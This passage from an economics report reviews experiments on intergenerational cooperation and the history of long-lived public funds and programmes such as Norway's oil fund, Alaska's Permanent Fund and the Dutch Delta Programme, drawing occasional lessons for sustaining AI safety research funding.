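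The rule could have this effect without making anyone more generous. If 65 percent of people preserve the pool in each generation, about 27 percent of chains will reach the fourth. If 27 percent of people who are free to choose also buy the rule, as in the first generation, and everyone bound by it renews it, about 47 percent of chains will. In the experiment, later generations tended to keep using the rule.

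There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. Ninety-seven people can fill only about 19 chains, so the survival figures probably come from recombining individual choices. The figures also come from an earlier version of the study. The 2025 paper reports the same general pattern, in which many people paid for the rule, more pools survived, and later generations kept using it.

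This experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people nearly always protect their successors when they decide alone. About 98 percent of Bayle's lone players in Montpellier held back in the first generation, but here 35 percent took everything. Bayle's players were visitors to science events, who may be unusually generous. Conflict among contemporaries makes people less likely to protect their successors, but some prefer the money even when they decide alone.

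Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues (2017), in *Climate Policy Commitment Devices*, tested a rule that even a selfish person might choose. Three players decided in turn whether to use one unit of a two-unit resource. Using a unit earned 6 points. At the end, each player earned another 8 points if the climate stayed stable. The chance of stability was 100 percent if both units remained, 50 percent if one remained, and zero if none did. In one version, the first player could give up 1 point to stop the other two from using the resource, much as cheap solar power might make later governments stop burning oil.

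If the later players use whatever they can, the first player's choice looks like this:

| First player's choice | Expected points for the first player | Expected points for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the resource, don't bind | 0 | 12 |
| Use a unit, don't bind | 6 | 12 |
| Leave the resource, bind the others | 7 | 23 |
| Use a unit, bind the others | 9 | 17 |

A selfish first player does best by using a unit of the resource and forbidding everyone else to do the same. This is unfair to the others but better for the group than no rule. Dengler and colleagues found that the option to forbid use reduced use of the resource, and that participants chose it even though it was costly. Because the game paid every player for a stable climate, it shows how binding rules affect people who already stand to gain from the distant outcome, but not how much they care about successors.

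Players also used less of the resource when they knew the limit, although the known limit was stricter because using even one unit guaranteed disaster. In the experiment by Balmford and colleagues, by contrast, players did about as well with an uncertain limit as with a known one.

The experimenters enforced the rule in both studies, but a real government can repeal its predecessor's law, as Israel's parliament did when it abolished the country's Commissioner for Future Generations in 2010. Harstad's idea of using inventions to make the right choice cheaper for successors avoids this weakness, because a government can't repeal them. Trained researchers and published tools for inspecting AI models may keep later funders investing more reliably than a promised budget would.

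### A member who speaks for later groups

An experiment at Kochi University of Technology in Japan gave future people a representative. In 2014, 210 students took part in 12 chains of three-person groups. Each group had ten minutes to discuss two options and decide how to share the money. In the first group, Option A paid 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced the value of both options by 900 yen for every later group, while choosing B left their value unchanged.

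In seven of the chains, the experimenters asked one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This member received a share of the current group's money like anyone else, and so had no financial reason to favor later groups.

Groups with a spokesperson chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60 percent), while groups without one chose it 7 times out of 25 (28 percent). By the end of the discussion, 70 percent of the spokespeople and 54 percent of the other members of their groups favored the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of members in groups without a spokesperson. The spokespeople therefore seem to have persuaded others as well as adding their own vote. They made the most difference in groups where few members were generous to begin with.

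With only 12 chains, the true size of the effect is uncertain. Each group saw its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard and inherited the consequences, so the 60 decisions were not independent. The students may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see.

People may not need a separate spokesperson. In a one-person version of the game with 36 situations, people made more sustainable choices if they first imagined themselves in the next generation (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*). Using a spokesperson and imagining oneself in the next generation are both methods of Future Design, an approach that Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* applies this approach to tax policy.

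### Why elected representatives did worse

Elected representatives can make cooperation harder if their voters want someone else to pay. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had 630 people play three climate games of ten rounds each. Each person had €40 per game. If a group contributed less than half its money, its members had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had kept.

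In 15 groups, six people each decided for themselves. Another 15 groups each had 18 people, divided into six "countries" of three, and one representative from each country spent the money of all three members. The first representatives were chosen at random. Before the second and third games, voters could re-elect their representative or choose someone else.

In the first game, 9 of the 15 groups of six individuals reached the target, but only 5 of the 15 groups with representatives did. That difference could be due to chance, but the representatives also contributed clearly less in total. Since nobody had elected them yet, the pressure of acting for others who were watching may alone have made them less generous.

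Representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. Across both elections, voters re-elected selfish representatives 42 times, and in 34 of those cases the representative was selfish again in the next game.

Fairer players often paid extra to reach the target, which kept the groups from collapsing. In one group, three selfish players contributed €44 instead of their fair share of €60, and the other three covered the missing €16. By the third game, groups with representatives did about as well as the others, but selfish players still earned more than fair ones.

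The experimenters told the Kochi spokespeople to speak for later groups, and nobody could vote them out for doing so. Milinski's representatives, by contrast, answered to people in the present who benefited if other countries paid. A negotiator at an international AI summit is in a similar position, since voters at home may prefer that other countries bear the cost of safety.

The two games also measured different things. Failure in Milinski's game hurt the players themselves, so it shows how representatives bargain with one another but not how they treat future people. Both results are compatible with electing most of a government and giving a separate official a fixed mandate to defend later generations. That official might need a vote, because the Kochi spokespeople took part in the decision and shared the money. Their success doesn't show that an adviser whom ministers can ignore would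 do as well.

### What predecessors did and what successors might do

People often treat their successors as their predecessors treated them. Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues, in *Forward-looking belief elicitation enhances intergenerational beneficence*, studied this with 1,378 people online. Each person could give up 10 cents to raise the next person's payment from 50 cents to 70. People who had received only 50 cents were less likely to contribute, so one selfish decision could affect several generations.

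Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of people contribute if their predecessor did, but only 35 percent if their predecessor didn't. In a long chain, about 47 percent would contribute. If something raised the lower rate to 55 percent, about 58 percent would contribute, because each extra contribution also encourages the next person.

Bosetti and colleagues asked people, before they decided whether to contribute, to guess how many of the next four participants would contribute. This simple question increased the contribution rate from 46 percent to over 60 percent, and it had the most effect on people whose predecessor had given nothing. It may have moved people's attention from the past to the future. It may also have hinted that contributing was the right thing to do.

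A foundation could ask its board to forecast its successors' safety spending before setting its own budget. Asking would cost almost nothing, but a question that works when people are giving up 10 cents may not work when a board is giving up $10 million. It may also stop working if the board answers it every year.

### Awareness, money and loyalty to a group

Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *When money is not enough*, compared concern for successors with a financial reward. Groups of four started with a pool of 100 units and played ten rounds. In each round, every player took 11, 5 or 0 percent of the pool, and the remainder grew by 30 percent. Over the ten rounds, the pool would shrink to about 4 units if everyone always took 11 percent and grow to about 148 if everyone always took 5 percent.

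Some groups learned that a new group would inherit the pool if at least 20 units remained, while other groups had no successors. Some players also received a bonus of one-third whenever they took 5 percent. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised the chance of leaving at least 20 units compared with groups that had neither successors nor a bonus.

| | First study (1,167 people) | Second study (1,093 people) |
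|---|---|---|
| Successors only | +22 | +21 |
| Bonus only | +2 | +14 |
| Successors and bonus | +25 | +27 |

The effect of the bonus alone could be due to chance in both studies. The bonus was too small to make restraint profitable, so these results don't rule out that money can work. With 100 units in the pool, a player who took 5 percent earned the equivalent of 6.7 units, while one who took 11 percent earned 11.

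The benefit of having successors was almost the same in both studies. However, the experiment compared people who had successors with people who didn't, so it doesn't show what a campaign to remind people of future generations would achieve. Groups with successors also saw after every round whether they were above 20 units, and this clear target may have helped them as much as concern for the next group did. The target was also lenient, since groups could use up four-fifths of the initial pool, whereas those in the original Intergenerational Goods Game could safely take only half.

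People also care about who their successors are. Imada, Inoue and colleagues, in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, divided 1,393 people into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each person then played a one-person version of the Kochi game. When the next player would come from their own group, 58 percent chose the sustainable option, compared with 49 percent when they knew nothing about the next player's group and 41 percent when that player would come from the other group. The sacrifice was just 45 pence, and only one player in ten received any payment.

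Imada and colleagues found the same pattern among 1,781 Japanese participants who imagined that the next players were Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality. In both studies, people felt more responsible for successors from their own group. This could be a problem for AI safety, because published findings help every country and company, including rivals. A government may win support for research more easily by emphasizing the benefits to its own citizens' descendants.

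### Which results are most reliable

The most secure finding is that groups usually fail when each member chooses freely. A direct replication of the original Intergenerational Goods Game and the German experiment with students, larger payments and smaller groups both found this again. The table ranks the possible remedies, and the bias toward one's own group, by the strength of the laboratory evidence that each has an effect.

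| Rank | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median vote that binds everyone | Very large effect in two studies that share an author |
| 2 | Knowing that successors will inherit the pool | Two large studies, the second a direct replication by the same researchers |
| 3 | Favoring one's own group's successors | Two large studies, the second with imagined payments |
| 4 | Paying to bind successors | Two independent experiments with different designs, one of them small |
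| 5 | Forecasting successors' choices | One large experiment with very small payments |
| 6 | A spokesperson for later groups | Large effect in 12 chains, with some support from a related method |
| 7 | Fines within a generation | One experiment with a borderline result |
| 8 | Elected representatives | One experiment, in which they did worse at first and about as well later |

The ranking would change if it measured usefulness to AI safety. Knowing that successors exist ranks high, but AI safety funders already know this. Binding rules and spokespeople rank lower because fewer people have tested them, yet a government or foundation could adopt either. No experiment here allowed a later group to repeal a rule or dismiss a spokesperson, as a new government can.

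## Public funds that successive governments kept or spent

Unlike the players in the laboratory, a new government can repeal its predecessor's rules or spend the money it inherits. Public funds that have lasted for decades are therefore useful evidence, but studying only those funds would be misleading. Norway's oil fund has professional managers, for example, but so does Alberta's far smaller fund. Comparing each success with a failure from a similar place, or from the same place at another time, is more informative.

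| Fund | Where the money comes from | What limits spending it | Latest balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | All the state's net oil and gas income | A political guideline, now 3% a year | 22,014 billion kroner |
| Alberta's Heritage Fund | At first 30% of resource revenue, recently budget surpluses | Ordinary provincial law | C$32.0 billion |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | At least 25% of mineral royalties | The state constitution, for the principal only | $91.9 billion |
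| Canada Pension Plan | Workers' and employers' contributions | Federal law that most provinces must agree to change | C$866.2 billion |
| US Nuclear Waste Fund | A fee on nuclear electricity, until 2014 | Annual votes in Congress | More than $40 billion |

The funds with the strongest legal protection don't always have the largest balances. Norway's fund is by far the largest of these, yet its spending limit is only an agreement among politicians. The American nuclear fund still has its money, but the repository it was meant to pay for hasn't been built.

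### Norway and Alberta

Norway and the Canadian province of Alberta both produce a lot of oil and gas, and each has between five and six million people. Alberta started its fund in 1976, and Norway made the first deposit in its own 20 years later.

The Norwegian state puts all its net petroleum income into the fund, and parliament votes each year on how much to take out to balance the budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that oil brings in 500 and other revenue falls 350 short of spending. Parliament withdraws 350 to cover the gap, and the fund gains 150. A minister who wants to spend 50 more has to ask publicly for a larger withdrawal.

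Alberta planned to deposit 30 percent of its resource revenue and spend the rest. It halved that share in the early 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices collapsed. Less than 5 percent of the revenue has gone into the fund over its lifetime, according to Unpublished's *Alberta's fund a cautionary tale for Carney's national sovereign wealth fund* (2026). For many years the province also spent most of the fund's investment income, which matters as much as the missing deposits. A dollar that earns 4 percent above inflation for 50 years grows to about $7 in real terms if the earnings stay in the fund, but stays at $1 at most if the government withdraws them every year.

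The Heritage Fund held C$32.0 billion in March 2026, according to the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Savings Trust Fund*, or about C$6,400 per Albertan. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reports that Norway's fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, or about 3.9 million kroner per Norwegian. At 7 kroner to the Canadian dollar, Norway's fund held nearly 90 times as much per person as Alberta's.

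Saving rules can't explain the whole gap. If Alberta had kept to 30 percent, it would have deposited at least six times as much. Six times its present balance is about C$190 billion, or 6 percent of what Norway has. Reinvested earnings would have multiplied that, but probably not enough to catch up. Norway collects more because it taxes oil profits at 78 percent and owns large stakes in its fields, while Alberta shares its tax base with the federal government. Norway was also lucky that oil prices rose for much of the period after its first deposits.

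Alberta, however, had the revenue to continue its deposits but used it for services and low taxes, so luck doesn't explain why they stopped. It still has no provincial sales tax. The province also gave its fund four original goals, which the economist Scott Goldsmith (2011) lists in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*: saving, reducing the burden of government debt, improving life in the province and diversifying the economy. A politician could therefore argue that spending the money on a local project served the fund's purpose.

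Professional managers did not prevent any of this, because they don't decide how much the government deposits or withdraws. Their independence isn't secure either. In November 2024 Alberta's finance minister dismissed the entire board of AIMCo, the public company that invests the fund, citing rising costs and weak returns. In Norway, the Ministry of Finance sets the overall investment strategy and the central bank carries it out. The bank's investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), reports in *Key figures* that Norway's fund earned 4.3 percent a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025.

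Alberta is again trying to build up its Heritage Fund, depositing C$2.8 billion in 2025–26 and leaving that year's earnings of C$2.4 billion in the fund. Cruz Radio's *Alberta Heritage Fund hits record $30B as province sets sights on $250B* describes a plan to reach C$250 billion by 2050. The fund returned 8.2 percent a year over the past five years, according to the Legislative Assembly of Alberta. At that rate, C$32 billion would grow to about C$212 billion in 24 years if nobody withdrew anything, so reaching the target would also require new deposits. The latest deposit came from surplus cash, an official told a legislative committee in April 2026, and a government that saves only its surpluses can avoid saving by budgeting so that none remains.

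### How Norway's spending rule bends

In 2001 Norway's parliament agreed that governments should, on average, spend no more of the country's oil fund than its expected return after inflation. The guide was 4 percent of the fund's value a year until 2017, when the government lowered it to 3 percent. The fund held 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025, so 3 percent is about 638 billion kroner for 2026.

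The rule allows governments to spend more in a recession and expects them to spend less in good years. Spending went above the guide in 2009, during the financial crisis, and again in 2020, when Covid-19 closed businesses, but both times it came back under within a few years. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the government for the first time took more out of the fund than it put in. Money is flowing in again, and in *The investments* (2026), NBIM records an inflow of 94 billion kroner in the first half of 2026.

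A limit that allows exceptions in an emergency has an advantage over a strict one, because a government might have abolished a strict limit in 2020. The exception is open to abuse, but Norway's parties have so far used it sparingly.

Governments have had little reason to break the spending rule, because the fund has grown so fast that the amount they may spend rises every few years. The fund held 2,908 billion kroner in September 2010, according to NBIM's *The results in brief*, and 4 percent of that was about 116 billion. Three percent of the September 2026 balance is about 660 billion. Governments therefore had nearly six times as many kroner to spend, even after lowering the rate from 4 to 3 percent.

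A long fall in share prices would be a better test. About 70 percent of the fund is in shares, and the central bank's board warns that its value could drop significantly. If the fund lost 30 percent, the amount set by the 3 percent guide would fall from 660 billion kroner to about 462 billion. Keeping spending at 660 billion would then take 4.3 percent of the fund each year, as much as it has earned on average since 1998. That could continue for a while without ruining the fund, but it would leave no margin if returns disappointed or another emergency followed.

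### Alaska's constitution and its two accounts

Soon after oil was discovered at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, Alaska sold leases for $900 million, seven times its annual budget. The state spent all the money before the oil began to flow and had to borrow from the oil companies against future revenue. In 1976, with that experience still recent, Alaskans voted two to one for a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25 percent of mineral royalties into a permanent fund.

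The amendment protects only the principal. The state may spend the income, which includes profits from selling investments. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, or APFC (2026), gives the balance at the end of June 2026:

| Part of the fund | Amount | What it takes to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | $59.4 billion | A constitutional amendment |
| Unrealized gains on the principal | $14.4 billion | They become income when the managers sell |
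| Committed to the 2027 budget year | $4.0 billion | The state has already committed it |
| Rest of the earnings reserve | $14.1 billion | A simple majority in the legislature |

Inflation can erode the principal's value without any change to the constitution that protects it. APFC calculates in its *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) that a dollar now buys only what 21 cents bought in 1980. The legislature can preserve the principal's purchasing power by moving some income into it each year, which Alaskans call inflation-proofing. In the 2026 budget year it moved nothing, although APFC estimated that $1.5 billion was needed. If legislators moved nothing every year and prices rose by 2.5 percent annually, the principal would lose 46 percent of its purchasing power in 25 years. The missed $1.5 billion is still in the earnings reserve, so a later legislature can move it to the principal or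 spend it.

Alaska's constitutional deposit rule has lasted much longer than Alberta's target, but it required much less saving. According to Goldsmith, 25 percent of royalties is only about 10 percent of Alaska's petroleum revenue once taxes are included, so politicians could still spend the other 90 percent. Oil revenue quadrupled after the Iranian Revolution of 1979, and Alaska abolished its income tax, created development agencies and still saved. The agencies relieved pressure on the fund to finance local projects, and the fund has a policy of not investing in Alaska. This is good evidence that a modest earmark can survive when money is plentiful, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if saving had required cuts.

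### Does paying the living protect the capital?

Since 1982 nearly every Alaskan, including children, has received an annual dividend from the fund's earnings. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed it, hoped recipients would stop politicians from raiding the fund. The dividend could link saving to a payment that voters want, as the pension does in Rangel's theory.

For many years the idea seemed to work. Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund* reports that in a 1999 advisory vote, Alaskans rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services by about four to one, even though the governor and most of the legislature's majority party supported it. By 2010 legislators had also made $7 billion in voluntary deposits, compared with $12 billion in required ones. Larger deposits meant larger dividends later, though many legislators also remembered the $900 million.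 Goldsmith thought Alaska would probably have a fund even without the dividend, but a much smaller one. He also predicted that no legislator would dare cut the dividend, for fear of losing every later election.

In June 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the money for Alaska Permanent Fund dividends, reducing it from $1.362 billion to $696 million. Each Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid. One serving and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, published on FindLaw, that the fund's income goes through the ordinary budget, so the governor may veto spending from it. The court based its decision on the wording of the 1976 amendment, which dedicates royalties to the fund but does not dedicate the fund's income to dividends.

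In 2018 the legislature limited how much the state can take from the fund each year, and the limit is now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. Legislators have since set the dividend annually, and it ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, according to *Establishment of the Alaska Permanent Fund*. In 2026 it was $1,000, plus a $200 energy payment. With nearly 600,000 recipients, the $1,000 dividend costs a little under $600 million, or about 15 percent of the $4.0 billion the state is taking from the fund. Most of the rest goes to public services.

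So the dividend's popularity didn't protect it from cuts, but the fund's principal survived. The fund was worth about $76 billion in 2023, according to The Alaska Current (2023), and nearly $92 billion three years later. This suggests that, at least in the short run, a large dividend isn't needed to preserve the principal when a constitution also protects it.

Other beneficiaries may have taken over the recipients' role. The fund now provides about two-thirds of the state's general revenue, so anyone who uses Alaska's schools or values its lack of an income tax has a reason to keep the fund healthy, but also a reason to want more money from it this year. Paying current residents protects the fund's capital only if they expect to still live in Alaska when overspending reduces their payments. Goldsmith points out that Alaskans often move in and out of the state, which weakens their reason to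 protect the fund.

Alaska's other savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, paid no dividend and held $9 billion when Goldsmith wrote. After the oil price fell in 2014, the state spent most of it, while the Permanent Fund's principal stayed intact. But the state had created the reserve to cover bad years, and legislators could use it without amending the constitution. Comparing the two funds therefore can't separate the effect of the dividend from that of the legal barrier.

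Alaskans are still arguing about both. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wants to amend the constitution's rules on the fund. One proposal would merge the two accounts and limit withdrawals to a percentage of the total. In 2023, when the earnings reserve held less than $5 billion, it looked possible that the state would run out of money it was allowed to spend while still owning tens of billions that it wasn't. Merging the accounts would prevent this. The fund has earned about 6 percent a year above inflation over 42 years, which suggests that a 5 percent limit would be safe.

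The campaigner Brad Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, opposes a merger without other changes because it would let the state keep spending in bad years by drawing on principal that is now protected. He would accept a merger if the amendment also capped state spending and guaranteed residents half of each withdrawal. Half of the latest withdrawal would have paid each resident about $3,300. The guarantee would make the dividend more secure, but it could give residents less reason to defend the principal, since they would receive half of any withdrawal that reduced it.

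### Canada's pension reform of 1997

The Canada Pension Plan began in 1966 with low contributions and a small reserve, on the assumption that later workers would pay for earlier ones. By 1995 the government's chief actuary expected the reserve to run out by 2015 and contributions to reach 14.2 percent of covered earnings by 2030. In 1997 the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from under 6 percent to 9.9 percent by 2003, trim some benefits and invest the extra money.

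Workers and their employers would together pay the Canada Pension Plan C$9.90 on every C$100 of covered earnings within a few years, so that their successors wouldn't have to pay C$14.20. The plan's fund held C$866.2 billion in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CPP Investments posts 0.5% loss for Q2, weighed down by fixed-income losses* (2026). The investment board reports in *The Fund* that the latest actuarial review found the plan can pay its pensions for at least 75 years.

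Since the plan began, changing it has required the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, with two-thirds of the population. This rule didn't prevent the shortfall, though many people credit it with protecting the reform that followed. The rule makes any existing arrangement hard to change, including a bad one.

The reformers therefore also changed what happens when governments disagree. If the actuary finds that contributions are too low and ministers can't agree on a remedy, contributions rise automatically and pensions temporarily stop keeping up with inflation. Before 1997, a deadlock would have left the problem to the next generation of workers. The automatic rule seems a better safeguard than the bar itself, because it doesn't need anyone to act at the right moment.

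The investment board was the other important change. The old plan had lent most of its reserve to the provinces cheaply, which gave them a reason to value it as a source of credit. The new board is required by law to seek the highest return it can without undue risk. Canadian investments fell from 74 percent of its holdings in 2005 to 12 percent in 2026, according to the Canadian Shield Institute's *CPPIB Report Card* (2026). That drop would be hard to explain if politicians were choosing the investments.

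Independence doesn't guarantee better returns. The institute notes that Canadian shares earned 12.6 percent a year over a decade while the fund earned 8.8 percent, although a fund that also holds bonds is likely to lag when shares boom. The board may face more pressure to invest at home. In September 2026, it and the investment company Brookfield launched a C$50 billion fund for major national projects (Global News, *CPP Investments and Brookfield just launched a $50B Maple Fund*, 2026). These projects might earn a full market return, so the new fund alone doesn't show that the board has given up its independence.

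Good markets helped a great deal. By September 2025, investment income accounted for C$539 billion, or 69 percent, of the fund's C$778 billion. Some of the rest comes from a separate increase in contributions and benefits that began in 2019. But governments agreed to raise contributions by more than half in 1997, before any of those investment gains existed, so the gains can't explain that decision.

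Self-interest is a more serious rival explanation. A worker aged 30 in 1997 will turn 65 in 2032, so many of the people who paid more were also protecting their own pensions. Canada's reform shows that voters will accept a cost now for a benefit 35 years away if they will receive it themselves.

### The US Nuclear Waste Fund

The United States saved money to dispose of used nuclear fuel and kept the money, but has not disposed of the fuel. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, nuclear power companies paid the federal government a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year contributed $10. In return, the Department of Energy promised to begin taking the companies' used fuel by January 1998, but the department still has no repository for the fuel.

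Budget rules made it hard to spend the money. Fees went to the Treasury automatically and reduced the reported deficit. Congress had to vote each year to spend them on a repository, and that spending counted against the same limits as other programs. If the fee raised $750 million and Congress gave the repository $250 million, the other $500 million helped finance the rest of the government, and the fund received Treasury bonds in exchange. To give the repository an extra $100 million the next year, Congress had to cut something else or raise the limit, even though customers had already paid the fee.

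The balance kept growing because the government credited the fund with interest, so anyone who judged the program by its savings would have called it a success.

The people who caused the delay also faced little budget pressure to end it. After the department missed its 1998 deadline, power companies sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion. The money comes from a permanent account that needs no annual vote, so Congress did not have to find room for it in its budget, as it did for building the repository.

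More generous budget rules might not have been enough, because there was also no agreed site. The 1982 law called for comparing several sites, but in 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada used its right to object in 2002, and Congress overruled it. The department applied for a license in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the department couldn't keep charging for disposal without a valid estimate of its cost, and the fee stopped the following year.

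Earmarking secured the fund's income, but nobody had secured the authority to spend it or a place to build. Those gaps, rather than a lack of wealth or a raid on the fund, explain the failure. A reserve for future AI safety research could fail in the same way if its managers needed annual permission to spend it, or if no one had trained the researchers.

Finland did better with a similar problem. Its nuclear companies also pay into a state fund, but they remain responsible for disposing of the waste and own the company that does it, which has dug a deep repository at Olkiluoto. The local municipality, Eurajoki, had a veto that parliament could not override, and it agreed to the project in 2000. Eurajoki already had reactors, which bring jobs and tax revenue, so its residents had more to gain than Nevadans did and more experience of the industry.

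## Long-lived research and protection programmes, and offices for future generations

The US Nuclear Waste Fund kept its money without disposing of any fuel. A program that protects people or produces knowledge has to use its money to produce results year after year, such as stronger dikes, better crops or a longer list of known asteroids, usually under governments that didn't start it. AI safety research also needs to keep producing results over the long term.

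### The Dutch Delta Programme

In February 1953 a storm broke the sea dikes of the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The country spent the next 44 years building dams and storm barriers. It then needed a way to keep funding flood protection before the next disaster instead of after it, which led to the Delta Act, in force since 2012. According to Envisioning's *The Delta Programme and its fund*, an independent Delta Commissioner proposes a program of work each year, legal safety standards make the work compulsory, and a separate Delta Fund keeps the money out of annual budget disputes.

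Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum chance of flooding for each stretch of dike. By 2050, nobody behind a dike should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood greater than 1 in 100,000. The Delta Programme put its progress on flood protection at 82 percent in its plan for 2026.

The Delta Programme also follows a fixed calendar. Its *Delta Plan* sets out the next six years in detail and the following six in outline, so a new government always inherits work already under way. The commissioner reports every year on budget day, and the programme's *The approach* lists the questions to answer, including whether new developments justify changing earlier decisions. A full review follows every six years. The fixed dates make it harder for officials to use a review to drop commitments when it suits them.

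The reviews have mostly found that the work is larger and more expensive than planned. In 2014 the government thought about 1,500 kilometers of flood defenses needed strengthening. By 2023 the figure was about 2,000 kilometers, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023). The government had set aside €12.6 billion for the work until 2050, but the ministry now expected it to cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion. The Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* reports that the program expects to have €27.4 billion for all its tasks until 2050 and to need €30.8 billion.

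In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, went much further, concluding that the country must at least double its spending on flood defenses, fresh water and adapting to climate change (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). That spending is now just over €11 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP. The commissioner can say this in public because the law sets a date for him to do so, but it doesn't oblige parliament to find the money.

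The Delta Fund supplies only a small part of that €11 billion. Its €27.4 billion works out at about €1.1 billion a year. Regional water authorities, some of which date from the 13th century, pay for much of the rest by taxing the residents they protect. They also pay half the cost of most dike upgrades. Their funding makes the program less dependent on the national budget.

Ministers can still weaken the fund without abolishing it. According to a 2026 budget paper on Rijksfinanciën, the Dutch government's budget website, the fund's cash no longer matched its planned work, partly because the government had withheld the usual inflation adjustment and moved money to later years. The ministry moved about €225 million from 2027 to 2026. As in Alaska, inflation can erode the value of a protected fund.

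The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found delays in nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase of the program's freshwater work, which ran from 2015 to 2021. Measures for the main water system were three years late on average, and delay almost always raised the cost. Fresh water has the same commissioner and fund as the dikes but no comparable legal standard, which may explain the delays. Another possible explanation is that drought is a newer worry for the Dutch than flooding.

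People paying today to strengthen a dike get a substantial share of the protection, but not most of it. This holds, for example, in the simplified population where everyone lives to 80 and births are constant, if the strengthened dike lasts 50 years and protects the same number of people throughout.

| Dike finished in | Protection going to today's adults | To today's children | To people not yet born |
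|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| 2050 | 16% | 23% | 61% |

Discounting at 3 percent a year raises the adults' share of the first dike's benefits to 51 percent. Rising seas would lower that share, because the dike would then prevent more harm in its later years. Flood protection is therefore a forward good that also benefits the people who pay for it. This makes the Dutch record weaker evidence about work whose benefits all come after 2050.

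### Agricultural research

Developing a new crop variety can take seven to 15 years, according to Food & Environment Reporting Network's *Dwindling funds imperil the ‘slow magic’ of agri-food research*. Farmers then take years to adopt it, and breeders use it as a parent of later varieties. The economists Julian Alston and Philip Pardey and their colleagues compared decades of public research spending in each American state with later farm productivity. In their preferred model, the effect of a year's spending peaks after about 24 years and takes about 50 to fade.

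They estimate that each dollar a state spends brings its own residents benefits worth $21 on average, after discounting. Benefits to other states raise the total to $32, so about a third of the gain goes to states that didn't pay for the research. Returns elsewhere are lower but still high. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D* reports a median return of about 10 to 1 across 722 estimates for developing countries and for CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centers.

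These ratios may be too high. Researchers are more likely to study programs that succeeded, and nobody can say exactly how much of a good harvest in 2000 came from an experiment in 1975. But even if the American figure is five times too high, each dollar spent still returns more than $4.

American federal and state spending on farm research has nonetheless fallen in real terms since 2002, after rising quickly for most of the 20th century and more slowly from about 1980, according to *Research, Productivity, and Output Growth in U.S. Agriculture*. UC Agriculture and Natural Resources quotes Alston's complaint that rich countries are cutting real funding "in spite of this evidence". The Crawford Fund's *Global agrifood R&D slowdown and the case for doubling investment* reports that public and private spending worldwide is still growing, but that growth slowed from 2.7 percent a year between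 1980 and 2015 to 1.9 percent between 2015 and 2021.

The long lag is an obvious explanation for underfunding. On a curve that peaks after 24 years, the first ten years return only about 20 cents of the $21, so a politician who looked a decade ahead would see a loss. Simple present bias explains much less, because with a $\beta$ of 0.7, a benefit of $21 still counts as nearly $15, far more than the cost. Selfishness toward the unborn isn't the main explanation either, since a 30-year-old taxpayer would be only 54 when the benefits peaked.

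However, politicians in 1950 faced elections just as often and still increased the budget, so something else must have changed. Companies began to spend far more on farm research, especially on seeds and biotechnology, which may have persuaded legislators that public money mattered less. But a company has little reason to study a farming practice that anyone can copy. Farmers also became a much smaller share of voters, and food a smaller share of household budgets. Farmers' representatives could still win money, but they preferred it in other forms. For every extra dollar the 2014 farm law gave to research, congressional analysts expected another $30 to $50 to go to new crop insurance and similar programs, which pay identifiable farmers within a few years.

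Congress began funding a network of state experiment stations in 1887. The network still exists, but its budget has lost purchasing power despite good evidence of high returns.

### Rothamsted's wheat field

In 1843 John Bennet Lawes began a wheat experiment on a field called Broadbalk, on his estate at Rothamsted, north of London. Some strips got manure, some got mixtures of chemical fertilizer, and one got nothing. Scientists have grown wheat there every year since.

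Lawes paid for the work himself and had a commercial interest in the results because he manufactured fertilizer. In 1889 he put £100,000 into a trust to continue the experiments after his death, which kept them going after he died in 1900 until others were willing to pay. The endowment later proved too small for a growing research station, and government grants began in about 1911. Today a public research council pays for much of the upkeep, along with the trust.

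By then the field had a record almost 70 years long, which a new funder couldn't buy. In 1919 the station hired the statistician Ronald Fisher to analyze its accumulated data, and he developed methods there that scientists now use in most disciplines. Rothamsted also stored samples of its crops and soils. Scientists have since used the archive to trace air pollution and fallout from nuclear tests, uses that Lawes couldn't have had in mind.

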